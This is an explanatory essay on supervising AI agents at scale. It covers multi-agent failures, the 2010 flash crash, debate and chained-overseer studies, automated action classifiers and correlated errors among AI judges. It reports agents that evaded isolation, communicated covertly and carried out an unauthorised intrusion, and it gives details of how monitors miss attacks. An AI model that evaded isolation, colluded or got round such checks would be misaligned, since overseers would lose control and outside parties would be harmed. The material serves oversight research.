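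METR's estimate of how quickly time horizons double is more reliable than its estimates of how long they are. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, LessWrong, 2026) reworks METR's analysis to allow for uncertainty about how long people need for each task. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but one plausible kind of systematic error could make the horizons 2.3 times too long or too short. If so, the true value of a horizon estimated at 40 hours could be anywhere from 17 to 92 hours.

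Some of the new tasks called for judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, and its staff found none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The article attributes this to training, in which developers reward models for success. That is easy in coding and mathematics, where software can check the answers, but much harder for tasks like choosing a research direction, where success is ill-defined or slow to confirm.

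So far, this roughly matches what Christiano predicted in 2019. It helps supervisors in one respect, because AI systems plan best where people can most easily check the outcome. But it also suggests that a planner could become very good at meeting stated targets while remaining poor at noticing what its owner forgot to state. Two judgement tasks from one organisation are weak evidence for either conclusion.

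AI companies' figures for their own work are much lower than METR's. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (November 2026) estimates how often the company's agents completed real research tasks by themselves. Between March and October, the success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. The rate also varied by type of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that runs finished models.

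In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Ramez Naam compares such figures with the benchmarks. He reports that AI systems reach 80% success on real tasks only when the work would take a human about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. He adjusted the OpenAI figure upward to account for tasks that were ambiguous or impossible. Estimates extrapolated from METR's benchmark are 41 and 33 times as long, respectively.

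| Tasks | Human working time | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| METR's test suite, as Faisal reports it | about a week | 50% |
| OpenAI's research tasks, October 2026 | 2 to 4 hours | 46% |
| OpenAI's research tasks, October 2026 | 4 to 8 hours | 35% |
| OpenAI's internal tasks, Naam's adjusted estimate | 16 minutes | 80% |
| Google's internal tasks, Naam's estimate | 9 minutes | 80% |

Part of the gap arises because METR's times are for generally skilled programmers, and Naam notes that an expert in the relevant field might be up to ten times as fast. The rest presumably arises because real work is messier than a test. A system that fails one in five 16-minute tasks does not plan better than its supervisor in general, though it may on particular tasks. But OpenAI's success rate on its longer tasks nearly tripled in seven months.

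Another way to measure planning is to ask who leads the work. Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, but its own models made the ratings. Four METR researchers then spent 11 weeks inside the company. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that staff told them research advanced mainly through AI assistance rather than fully autonomous contributions, although there were signs that autonomous contributions would soon matter more. The two accounts are compatible because a person still supervises the tasks that Claude "leads".

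METR also concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before (plausibly 1.3 to 3 times), and that AI assistance probably explained most of the increase. Outsiders can't check this very well. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted the most important evidence, saying it could help competitors. Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs explains much of the acceleration.

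In September, OpenAI reported that people had intervened in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks its agents completed successfully. An intervention might have rescued a failing plan or answered a question, so the figure doesn't show how much of the planning people did.

People may be handing the organisation of work over to AI agents sooner than expected. Mollick had expected managers to spend years learning how to divide jobs among agents, and now thinks he was wrong. When he asked OpenAI's programming agent, Codex, to brainstorm ideas for an article, it started three agents by itself, and it started thirteen after he described three teams in a few sentences. In the Navier-Stokes work, OpenAI chose the problems, sorted the agents into a few groups and changed direction once. Codex passed the best ideas between groups, and the agents organised the rest. Mollick doesn't know how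 well this would work for the long, unglamorous tasks that fill most of an organisation's time, and he still thinks AI is too limited to replace large amounts of human work.

A manager who divides a job herself knows who is responsible for each part and which parts depend on others. If the agents divide it, she has to find this out before she can decide what to check, and by then they may have changed the arrangement.

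## Supervising groups of agents that affect one another

A supervisor can check each of her agents and still miss a harm that no single agent causes. Suppose the shopkeeper now owns 20 shops, each with a purchasing agent that may spend up to $500 a day. All 20 agents read the same forecast of heavy rain, and each orders $450 worth of umbrellas. A careful reviewer would approve any one of these orders, but together they cost $9,000. The business has only $6,000 in the bank, so it can't pay its staff's wages that afternoon.

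Hiring a reviewer for every shop wouldn't help, because each reviewer would see a single, sensible order. Somebody has to watch the total, which requires knowing beforehand which total matters.

### The stock-market crash of 6 May 2010

Automated systems have long reacted to one another in financial markets. On 6 May 2010, American share prices were already falling on news of the European debt crisis. At 2:32 p.m. a mutual fund company began to sell 75,000 E-Minis, worth about $4.1 billion, according to MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010), which carries an edited summary of the official report. E-Minis are futures contracts that track an index of 500 large American companies. The company used a program set to sell 9% of the volume traded in the previous minute, regardless of price or time.

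High-frequency traders, whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought many of the contracts and soon sold them on, often to one another. In one 14-second period they traded over 27,000 contracts but ended up holding only about 200 more. This trading raised the volume, which made the fund's program sell faster.

The price of an E-Mini fell by more than 5% in four and a half minutes. Duffy (2010), testifying to the US Senate for CME, the exchange that runs this market, described a drop of 12.75 points, or more than 1%, in about half a second. Nobody watching a screen could have assessed that drop in time to act. At 2:45:28 the exchange's software paused trading for five seconds. Buyers returned, and the price steadied and then rose, even though the fund's program kept selling until about 2:51.

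By then a second crisis had begun in individual shares. Many trading firms had programmed their systems to stop after a sharp price movement so that staff could decide whether it was safe to continue. A regulator might well ask for this kind of human oversight. But these firms normally stood ready to buy, and when many of them stopped at about the same time, some shares had almost no buyers left. A few sold for a penny, and others for $100,000. Most prices were back to normal by about 3 p.m. After the market closed, the exchanges agreed to cancel over 20,000 trades made at prices at least 60% away from those of a few minutes earlier.

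Staff at two regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), concluded in *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010) that a large automated sale can trigger extreme price movements in a market under stress, and that automated programs reacting to one another can quickly drain it of buyers. The commissions themselves took no position on these conclusions.

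A good reviewer might have objected to the fund's instructions. This sale took 20 minutes, whereas the same company had earlier taken more than five hours to sell as many contracts, using some manual trading and programs that factored in price and time. But *The Flash Crash*, a set of slides on the same market, reports 15,422 traders and about 5.1 million contracts that day, so the fund's sale was only about 1.5% of the volume. A reviewer at one of the firms that paused would have found nothing to correct, because pausing was prudent for each firm.

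The programs in the 2010 crash followed fairly simple rules, so the crash is limited evidence about agents that plan. A better planner might foresee the combined effect of everyone selling and either hold back or sell first.

### Counting the relations

If any two agents can affect each other, the number of pairs grows much faster than the number of agents. Each of n agents can pair with n − 1 others, and multiplying the two counts every pair twice, so the number of pairs is

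n(n − 1) / 2

Ten agents form 45 pairs, and 1,000 agents form 499,500. When the shopkeeper adds an eleventh agent, she has one more agent and ten more pairs to check.

The management consultant V. A. Graicunas argued in 1933 that even this understates a manager's job, because people behave differently in groups. He counted the manager's relationship with each subordinate (n), each subordinate's relationship with each other one, counted once from either side (n(n − 1)), and the manager's dealings with each subordinate in the company of every possible set of the others (n(2^(n−1) − 1)). These add up to

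n(2^(n−1) + n − 1)

With five subordinates, there are 5 + 20 + 75 = 100 relationships. A sixth raises the total to 222, so a 20% larger team has more than twice as many relationships.

| Subordinates or agents | Pairs | Graicunas's relationships |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10 | 100 |
| 6 | 15 | 222 |
| 10 | 45 | 5,210 |
| 20 | 190 | 10,486,140 |
| 1,000 | 499,500 | a number with 304 digits |

The formula counts every relationship that could exist, but most never do. Many managers have 20 subordinates, and none of them supervises the ten million relationships the formula gives for a group that size. A thousand agents that send reminders from separate calendars have no relationships to supervise. If each of 1,000 agents works with four others, there are 2,000 active pairs, or 0.4% of the possible pairs. Doubling the number of agents only doubles the number of active pairs if each agent still works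 with four others.

It is hard to know which agents are affecting one another. The 20 purchasing agents never exchanged a message, but they drew on the same bank account. Shared resources can also make supervision easier. The 15,422 traders in the E-Mini market formed about 119 million possible pairs, but they affected one another largely through a single price, which the exchange could monitor.

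### How groups fail

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) sorts group failures by what the agents want and whether anybody wants them to cooperate. In miscoordination, agents with the same goal fail to work together. Two agents at one shop might both notice milk is running low and each order 20 cartons, when the shop can sell only 20 before they spoil. The owner can find this kind of failure fairly easily, because she can see both orders.

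Conflict occurs when agents with different goals fail to cooperate. Agents for two rival shops might keep outbidding each other for the last pallet of bottled water until the winner pays more than it can recover by selling the water. Hammond and colleagues stress that aligning every agent with its owner does not prevent conflict when the owners' interests diverge.

Collusion is unwelcome cooperation. For example, the pricing agents of two competing shops might both learn that neither gains by undercutting the other, so customers pay more. A reviewer at either shop would see only steady prices and a healthy profit, and would have little reason to object. Detecting the collusion requires data from both shops, which competitors may be unwilling or not allowed to share.

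A cascade can turn any of these failures, or an ordinary mistake, into a much larger one. Suppose an agent records a delivery that never arrived, a second agent cancels the next order because of it, and a third advertises goods the shop doesn't have. If each fault causes R further faults on average, and R is below 1, then one original fault leads to an average total of

1 / (1 − R)

faults, including itself. That is 2 faults when R is 0.5 and 10 when R is 0.9. Once R reaches 1, the average has no limit. Giving agents a few more connections could raise R from 0.9 to 1.1, which fits the observation in Hammond and colleagues' report that small changes in a network can dramatically change how the whole group behaves.

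Agents can also fail at the same time without one causing the others to fail. If 1,000 agents each have an independent 1% chance of failing on a given day, about ten fail each day, and a supervisor can plan for that. If they are copies of one model and share a weakness, they might all work for 99 days and all fail on the hundredth. The average is still ten failures a day, but a staff hired to handle that many could not handle 1,000 at once.

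Hammond and colleagues draw on real events and experiments, but they wrote when groups of advanced agents were still rare, and their categories don't show how often each failure happens. They point out that developers mostly test AI systems one at a time, and such tests can't reveal failures that occur only when several agents interact.

### When there is too much to supervise

Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, list "oversight that saturates faster than humans can intervene" among the dangers. Oversight saturates when agents produce more work that needs attention than the available people can handle. This can happen to a single reviewer who takes on too many agents. When the agents affect one another, it can happen suddenly, because they tend to need help at the same time. If 20 agents each raise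 one five-minute question a day, the shopkeeper has 100 minutes of work, which she can spread over the day. If a wholesaler goes bankrupt at noon and all 20 agents ask what to do, the last one gets its answer at 1:40 p.m.

On 6 May 2010, some firms switched off their automated trading systems and traded by hand, but trading volume had risen almost tenfold, so their staff could keep up with only some of the shares they normally traded.

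In July 2026, supervisors failed to keep up with a much larger group of agents. OpenAI was testing its models' computer security skills with tens of thousands of agents, which it meant to keep apart. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), roughly 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and exchanged over 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July. About 700 took part in an unauthorised intrusion into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The dates below come from the technical report that OpenAI published in August and from its shorter account, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

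| 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees an agent using an unapproved message board, and some forbidden internet access |
| 27 June | A security alert leads responders to agents in a test; on-call staff advise that the test need not stop |
| 5 July | After an outage and another alert, staff take the affected service offline |
| 7 July | Security tests resume |
| 8 July | Agents set up a new message board |
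| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face's systems |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion, without knowing who was behind it |
| 19 July | An alert about unusual activity starts an investigation at OpenAI |
| 20 July | OpenAI links its agents to the intrusion, tells Hugging Face and begins containment |
| 25 July | OpenAI stops all training and use of the model mainly responsible |

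Eleven days after the message board returned, an alert started the investigation that uncovered the agents' activity. OpenAI connected the activity to the intrusion at Hugging Face a day later, nine days after the intrusion began and four days after Hugging Face had announced it.

Reading all 14,000 messages and files a day, at 30 seconds each, would have taken about 117 hours, or a day's work for roughly 20 people reading six hours each. The three outside investigators later spent six days at OpenAI and used about $400,000 worth of free access to its models because they had to leave much of the reading to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable.

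But a supervisor could have learned that the agents were communicating by reading a small sample of their records. Suppose she had opened a random 1% of the records and recognised the message board whenever she saw it. Within a few hours, when just over 50 agents had joined the board, she would have had about a 40% chance of finding at least one of those agents. With 1,200 agents on the board, she would almost certainly have found several.

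OpenAI says that one team observed the message board in May, but that the leaders who handled the July outage did not know it existed or grasp how much it mattered. Staff treated the symptoms they found as a security fault in one service and repaired it. One person assigned to put the separate reports together might have helped more than additional reviewers.

These tests ran with fewer safeguards than OpenAI's products have. The company says its usual safeguards would have flagged the activity as unsafe, which may be right, but this is the company's own assessment.

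### Supervising the group itself

If people can't follow every interaction, they can set rules for the group as a whole, such as a limit on its total activity. The shopkeeper could have paid her workers' wages if her bank had capped the 20 agents' combined spending at $4,000 a day. She would have lost some sales, since the agents that ordered last would have got nothing even if their shops needed umbrellas most. She could have reserved $200 a day for each shop instead, but then money would have gone unspent in the dry towns.

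A limit also has to depend on something the agents don't drive up themselves. In 2010, the fund's program was limited to 9% of recent trading volume, so when other traders passed the same contracts back and forth, the volume rose, and so did the number of contracts the program could sell. A fixed cap on contracts per minute would not have risen with the panic. OpenAI's July case suggests that a limit on traffic can also work as an alarm. The agents were so active that they knocked out the service they were misusing, and a limit set below that level might have drawn attention to the misuse sooner.

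Automatic halts are useful when a limit fails or nobody thought to set one. CME's pause stopped both buyers and sellers, and it worked within five seconds. The trading firms' separate pauses removed buyers while sell orders kept arriving. A company that stops its own agents in a crisis may therefore protect itself but make the crisis worse for everyone else. CME Group (2010) drew a similar lesson and urged regulators to require brief pauses and uniform price limits across all connected markets.

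Regulators adopted much of this over the next three years. The first new rule, in June 2010, paused trading in a single share for five minutes if its price had moved by 10% within five minutes. The later rules, as the SEC's *Investor Bulletin* describes them, were:

| Rule | Trigger | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Price bands for single shares, from April 2013 | Price reaches the edge of a band around its average over the last five minutes | No trades outside the band; a five-minute pause if the price doesn't move back within 15 seconds |
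| Market-wide halt, from February 2013 | Index of 500 companies falls 7% or 13% in a day, before 3:25 p.m. | All trading stops for 15 minutes |
| Market-wide halt, from February 2013 | Same index falls 20% in a day | All trading stops until the next day |

The older market-wide halts required a fall of at least 10% and did not trigger on 6 May. The new 7% threshold probably would have triggered a halt, because the main indices were already down over 4% when they fell another 5% to 6%.

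Halts also cause problems. Mistaken trades triggered some of the single-share pauses, which is one reason the SEC replaced them with bands that block such trades in advance. People may also rush to trade before a halt begins. The Los Angeles Times' *SEC Approves New ‘Circuit Breakers’ for Stock Trading* reports that, after trading ended early on 27 October 1997, many brokers and regulators thought the prospect of a halt might have sped up the fall. Critics in FOW's *Circuit breakers come into force on US stocks and options* worried that traders would be even keener to sell once a halt ended. These are opinions that nobody can test by rerunning the same day without the halt. The rules adopted after 2010 did not end the problem. Pollackov, who worked for a company that runs exchange-traded funds, partly blames the disruption of 24 August 2015 on the breakdown of mechanisms that regulators had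 designed to keep markets calm.

Stopping AI agents could do more harm than stopping a market. Trading can pause for five seconds without much harm, but a halt might come after the shopkeeper's agents have paid for frozen fish and before they have booked a van to collect it. Agents would need points at which they could stop safely. Deciding when to stop them is also harder, because no single number sums up a group of agents doing many different jobs the way a price sums up a market.

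Separating agents directly reduces the number of relations between them. Splitting 1,000 agents into 100 isolated groups of ten cuts the possible pairs from 499,500 to 4,500. But if one group discovers that a supplier is cheating, the other 99 have to find out for themselves. OpenAI lets some agents communicate because they work better together, and its July tests show how hard it is to keep the rest apart when they share any service. It has since promised more isolated test environments and tighter limits on internet access. Its response also included delaying the training of its most advanced models. Separation also doesn't stop agents from affecting one another through the outside world, as the umbrella buyers did through their bank account.

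When agents belong to different owners, nobody can limit, halt or separate all of them without some common authority. A stock exchange is one such authority. It doesn't need to understand each trader's strategy, because it controls which trades can happen and can cancel some of them afterwards. But cancelling trades can also do harm. The exchanges cancelled only trades more than 60% away from a reference price, and many firms complained that the process was not transparent. Regulators found that uncertainty about which trades will be cancelled can make firms less willing to trade, which is especially harmful in a crisis.

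Reid and colleagues distinguish three settings by how far the agents fall under a common authority. In the first, one organisation governs every agent and can stop them all, as the shopkeeper can. In the second, several organisations deploy agents under agreed rules, and no single organisation controls all the agents. In the third, agents interact on public infrastructure such as the open internet, with no central authority.

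*Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) proposes extending authority to the third setting through a public registry that ties each agent to a legally responsible person, along with a way to revoke an agent's authority to act. The paper argues that ordinary courts are too slow for this. California, for example, sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026, four months after the Hugging Face intrusion, alleging that the company had tested powerful models without adequate safeguards and monitoring. A registry could make it much faster to identify whose agents are causing trouble, but it would give its operator a great deal of power over businesses that depend on agents.

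## Using AI systems to supervise other AI systems

A company that can't hire enough people to supervise its AI agents can have other AI agents do most of the supervising. Suppose any supervisor, human or machine, can handle ten agents. One person then supervises ten AI managers, each manager supervises ten AI team leaders, and each team leader supervises ten agents that do the work. With these three layers of supervision, one person oversees 1,000 working agents, and a fourth layer would raise that to 10,000. The 1,000 workers need 110 AI supervisors, so if a supervisor uses as much computing power as a worker, supervision adds only 11% to the computing bill.

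The price is that she hears about the workers only through reports. News of a problem has to travel from the worker to its team leader, from the team leader to a manager, and from the manager to her. If each report passes on 95% of what matters, the share that reaches her is

0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 ≈ 86%

Six layers of supervision, enough for a million workers, would deliver about 74%. If each report passes on only 80%, three layers would deliver about half. Human firms have the same problem, and in *Hierarchical Control and Optimum Firm Size*, Williamson (1967) treated it as a limit on how large they can grow.

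The calculation depends on some strong assumptions. It treats everything that matters as equally likely to get lost, but a summary will probably mention a warehouse fire and leave out an odd invoice that is the first sign of fraud. It also assumes that each layer loses different things. If every layer runs the same model, and that model never recognises a certain kind of problem, the bottom layer drops all such problems and the layers above pass on the rest. In that case 95% reaches the top, but the person never hears about that kind of problem. The calculation also counts only omissions, not false reports or instructions that get garbled on the way down.

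She also needs time to deal with the problems that reach her. If each of the 1,000 workers has one such problem a week, and each problem takes her 5 minutes, she has 83 hours of work a week. The managers and team leaders therefore have to settle most problems themselves, so the scheme depends on how well AI systems judge one another's work.

### Debate

Scalable oversight refers to methods for weaker overseers, human or machine, to supervise stronger AI systems, usually with AI help. One such method is debate, which Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018. Two equally capable AI systems argue for opposite answers, and a weaker judge decides between them. The judge may be unable to find the flaw in a clever argument, but the opposing system has a strong incentive to point it out.

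In theory, this can save the judge an enormous amount of reading. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, describe a debate in which one side writes out every step of a calculation and the other points to a single step that it claims is wrong. The judge checks only that step. For a calculation with s simple logical steps, the judge has to read at most

log₂(s) + 3

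bits, where a bit is a single yes or no. With about a million steps, that is 23 bits. Twenty of them identify the disputed step, and the other three give its result and its two inputs.

The proof assumes that the debaters have unlimited ability, so the honest one always finds the error, and that the steps follow fixed rules. If the shopkeeper's agent proposes a three-year lease on a freezer, a rival could check the sums this way. But neither debater could object that the shopkeeper is retiring in the spring unless she had told them.

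Experiments with real judges have given mixed results. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), Carro, Mester and colleagues tested people on scientific and technological topics that most of them knew little about. Each participant chose between two statements, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. The researchers balanced the groups so that about half of the participants started with a mistaken belief about the topic. Debate raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, compared with the 50% expected from random guessing. Accuracy did not improve when a single AI system argued for one of the statements. Weighted voting among several human judges produced a larger gain, from 45.8% to 65.3%.

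A company with three layers of supervision would mostly use AI judges, for which the results were less encouraging. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from about 85% to 90%, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85% to 79%, though that drop could be due to chance. In most settings, weaker models did not improve nearly as much as people did.

In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) had one model propose solutions to programming and logic problems, a second criticise or endorse them, and a weaker third judge whether they were correct. The critic improved the judge's score by 7 to 16 points in three of five combinations of models and made no difference in the other two. A plausible explanation is that a critic helps when it is better than the judge at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones and the judge checks its claims. In the two failures, the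 critic was no better than the judge, and the judge checked less once it had a critic's opinion. Five combinations are too few to establish a rule, as Elasky and colleagues acknowledge. A single critique produced nearly all the improvement, and further rounds of argument added nothing measurable, so a company could get most of the benefit without paying for a full debate.

Weak judges may also do better when the models cooperate. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) had two models work through their disagreement step by step instead of arguing. The weakest judge did 6.3% better with this method than with debate, but two stronger judges did 3.7% and 2.8% worse. These figures come from a single pair of models.

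### Chains of overseers

If the gap in ability between overseer and agent is too large, people could use a model they trust to check a slightly stronger one, then use that one to check a stronger one still. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) estimated how often such a chain would succeed.

They treated oversight as a game between a "Guard", which oversees, and a "Houdini", which tries to defeat the oversight. They had many language models play one another in both roles and gave each model two Elo scores per game, one as Guard and one as Houdini. As with Elo ratings in chess, the Guard's chance of winning depends on the gap between its score and the Houdini's. It is 50% when the scores are equal and about 9% when the Houdini's score is 400 points higher.

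The researchers also took a general Elo score for each model from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers and vote for the better one. If two models' scores differ by 400 points, voters would prefer the stronger model's answer about ten times in 11. This gap alone doesn't determine the result of an oversight game, because a game may be easier for one side. The researchers therefore fitted lines to show how skill in each role rises with general ability, and used them to calculate a chain's chance of success.

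| Game | What the overseer has to do | Success at a general gap of 400 |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Decide which of two debaters is defending the right answer | 51.7% |
| Mafia | As one of five villagers, find the secret enemy in the group by discussion and voting | 13.5% |
| Backdoor code | Decide whether a program contains a deliberately hidden fault | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Keep a fictional company's AI from escaping, in a story that a third model narrates | 9.4% |

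The gap is between the first trusted model and the final, strongest one, and the chain succeeds only if every Guard in it wins. The percentages assume the best number of steps for each game. The 51.7% for Debate, though far higher than the rest, is close to no oversight at all, because a judge who guessed would be right half the time.

More steps make each gap smaller but add chances to fail. For example, suppose that a model's skill in both roles rises point for point with its general score, and that the game gives the Guard a fixed head start. The chance that a chain holds across a 400-point gap is then:

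| Guard's head start | One step | Two steps | Three steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9% | 6% | 3% |
| 400 points | 50% | 58% | 56% |
| 800 points | 91% | 94% | 94% |

When a game favors neither side at equal ability, adding oversight steps makes oversight less effective. When it favors the overseer, extra steps help a little, but the advantage matters much more than the number of steps. Developers would therefore gain more by choosing tasks in which checking is easier than cheating. Debate came closest to this in one respect, since judges improved with general ability while debaters did not. In the backdoor code game, the models trying to evade oversight (Houdinis) improved faster than the models overseeing them (Guards).

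These are games, and the Houdinis misbehaved because the researchers told them to. The hidden faults were often obvious to humans, and a model that can tell a story about escaping may be unable to escape. The models were also much weaker than those of 2026. The calculation gives the overseer one contest per step, but a real overseer may get many chances to notice a problem, or a single missed problem may be disastrous. The percentages are more useful for comparing kinds of oversight than for predicting how often any of them would work.

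### An automated check in daily use

Companies already rely on AI systems to check AI agents, usually on routine actions. In Claude Code's auto mode, an automated check replaces most requests for the user's approval. *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) records that by 12 November 2026, interactive sessions on every plan started in this mode.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a classifier, itself a Claude model, that decides whether to approve an agent's actions. The agent can read files and edit those in the user's project without this check, but most other actions, including shell commands and web requests, go to the classifier. The classifier receives the user's messages and the action the agent wants to take. Anthropic removes the agent's own explanations so that the agent can't talk the classifier into approving something. It also removes the files and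 web pages the agent has read, because they may contain hostile instructions, and uses a separate filter to scan them.

The classifier applies more than 20 rules against actions such as destroying data, sending it outside the company, weakening security or skipping a required review. In one case, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches" (old parallel versions of the code), and the agent tried to delete a whole batch from the shared server. Auto mode would block this because the request was vague and the deletion was irreversible.

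When the check blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way to proceed. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in one session, the decision goes back to the user. If no user is present, the program stops.

The classifier works in two stages. A fast stage answers only yes or no and errs towards blocking, then a slower one reasons about whatever the fast stage flagged. Anthropic published these error rates:

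| Test | Fast stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless actions blocked, out of 10,000 by agents working for Anthropic's staff | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Real actions that went beyond what the user wanted, missed out of 52 | 6.6% | 17% |
| Artificial attempts to leak data, missed out of 1,000 | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second stage removes about 95% of the false alarms but lets more dangerous actions through. With only 52 real cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but was wrong about what the user had agreed to. For example, it might treat "clean up the PR", a request to tidy a proposed change, as permission to overwrite the code's shared history, when the user could have quickly clarified what they meant.

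Anthropic later had Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, test the check with artificial attacks. After improvements, the check missed 7% of those attacks, down from 12%.

OpenAI has a similar system for its coding agent, Codex. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2026) describes a separate agent that approves or denies actions that would reach outside Codex's restricted workspace. OpenAI reports that sessions stop for human approval about 200 times less often than under manual approval. According to OpenAI's documentation, the system interrupts Codex after three denials in a row, or ten in the last 50 reviews, and the user can overrule a denial.

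### Comparing flagged sessions

Anthropic compared flagged sessions and found serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the automated check. A model scored each session for harm from 0 to 10, and a score of at least 7 counted as serious. The comparison covered only accounts that had agreed to such analysis.

The users chose which sessions got the check, and they may have kept manual approval for riskier work. If the sessions had been assigned at random, the two groups would have differed only by chance.

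Different flagging rates alone could produce the whole gap. Suppose there were 100,000 sessions of each kind, and 63 of each did serious harm. If the systems flagged 1,000 of the manual sessions and 2,625 of the automated ones, including all the harmful sessions, the rates of serious harm among flagged sessions would be exactly 6.3% and 2.4%. The check would appear to have cut serious harm by more than half, even though it had prevented none. The grader was also a model, so it may have missed the same harms as the check, which would make the check look better than it is.

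The result is consistent with Anthropic's experiment, in which paid testers stopped far fewer dangerous commands than the check did. The check may well be safer than a typical user who clicks through prompts. But neither comparison shows how it performs against a careful reviewer, and Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes themselves.

### When checkers make the same mistakes

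A second checker is only useful if it catches what the first one misses. Suppose two checkers each miss 10% of dangerous actions. If their errors are independent, they both miss 10% of 10%, or 1%. If they make exactly the same errors, they both miss 10%, and the second adds nothing. When the correlation between their errors is ρ, the share that both miss is

0.1² + ρ × 0.1 × 0.9

Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured the correlation between AI judges' errors by having models choose the better of two answers. Among ten judges built from five small open-weight models, it averaged 0.21. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were far more accurate, at 91% to 93%, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56. They made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. If two checkers with that correlation each missed 10% of dangerous actions,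 about 6% of those actions would get past both.

Choosing a different company's model as the second checker doesn't seem to help much. Hossain and colleagues found that leading models' errors were about as similar across companies as within the same company. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Kim, Garg and colleagues studied over 350 models and found that more accurate models shared more of their errors, even across companies. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the one-third expected by chance. A model that graded others against its own answers overrated weaker models because it marked shared mistakes as correct. An AI team leader could approve an AI worker's mistake for the same reason.

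Large panels have the same weakness. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine models from seven families on whether one sentence follows from another. Together the models were equivalent to about two independent judges, while human annotators were equivalent to between four and six on the same measure. When all nine models agreed, they were still wrong about 9% of the time. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3% on a test of legal knowledge, below the best single model's 90.5%. At least one of the 15 had the right answer 98.4% of the time, but the vote couldn't identify which model was right.

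The most relevant evidence on supervising AI planners is probably about forecasting, because plans depend on predictions. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found that the forecasting errors of three models had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 among people. If one model wrongly expects a dry summer and plans to order no umbrellas, a second model reviewing the plan will probably approve it.

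Most of these studies used test questions, so the errors of models that check agents' actions may overlap more or less than in the studies. Some of the answers counted as errors were only disagreements with the majority of human annotators. Companies can reduce the overlap by mixing strong models with weak ones, which tend to fail on different questions but also fail more often. In Hossain and colleagues' main test, a majority vote of the three strong models was right 93.3% of the time, compared with 91.5% for a mixed panel of 11.

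### What monitoring costs

Monitoring requires computing power, storage and people. *We Can’t Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here’s What It Will Take* (Srikumar and Nguyen, 2026) gives the example of a bank whose agents verify new customers' identities and credit histories. Recording every model call and reasoning step would be too expensive to be practical, and several companies hold parts of the record.

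The computing cost of supervision has fallen quickly in at least one case. Anthropic's classifiers for detecting forbidden content in its models' output once added 23% to the cost of running a model. The company cut this to about 1% by running a light check on everything and using the more expensive analysis only for suspicious cases. It also stopped charging most Claude Code subscribers for the extra text that auto mode's classifier processes.

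The cost of human review is harder to reduce. If 1,000 agents each take 1,000 actions a day, a check that wrongly blocks 0.4% of them raises 4,000 false alarms. Reviewing these at 3 minutes each would take 200 hours, or a day's work for 33 people. That is far fewer than the 8,300 reviewers needed to read every action, but still far more than one person for 1,000 agents. This is a good reason to send blocked actions back to the agent before asking a person to review them.

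OpenAI built the cost of human attention into its automated code reviewer, which should raise a possible fault only if the expected benefit is positive:

chance it is right × cost saved − cost of checking − chance it is wrong × cost of a false alarm

Suppose a warning would save $50 if right, costs $5 to check and does $10 of damage if wrong. A warning with a 60% chance of being right is worth $21 on average. One with a 20% chance loses $3 on average, so the reviewer should withhold it, even though one in five such warnings would be right. OpenAI says it knowingly accepted catching somewhat fewer problems in return for fewer false alarms.

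Srikumar and Nguyen recommend that companies monitor agents according to risk, giving little attention to one that summarises meetings and much more to one that checks loan applications. This saves money only if somebody classifies the agents correctly and notices when a harmless one gets new powers.

### What is left for people

If supervision requires a person who could notice a harmful action and stop it in time, an agent checked only by an AI system is autonomous, even if the checker is excellent. People can still direct the arrangement as a whole, but they must keep several jobs for themselves.

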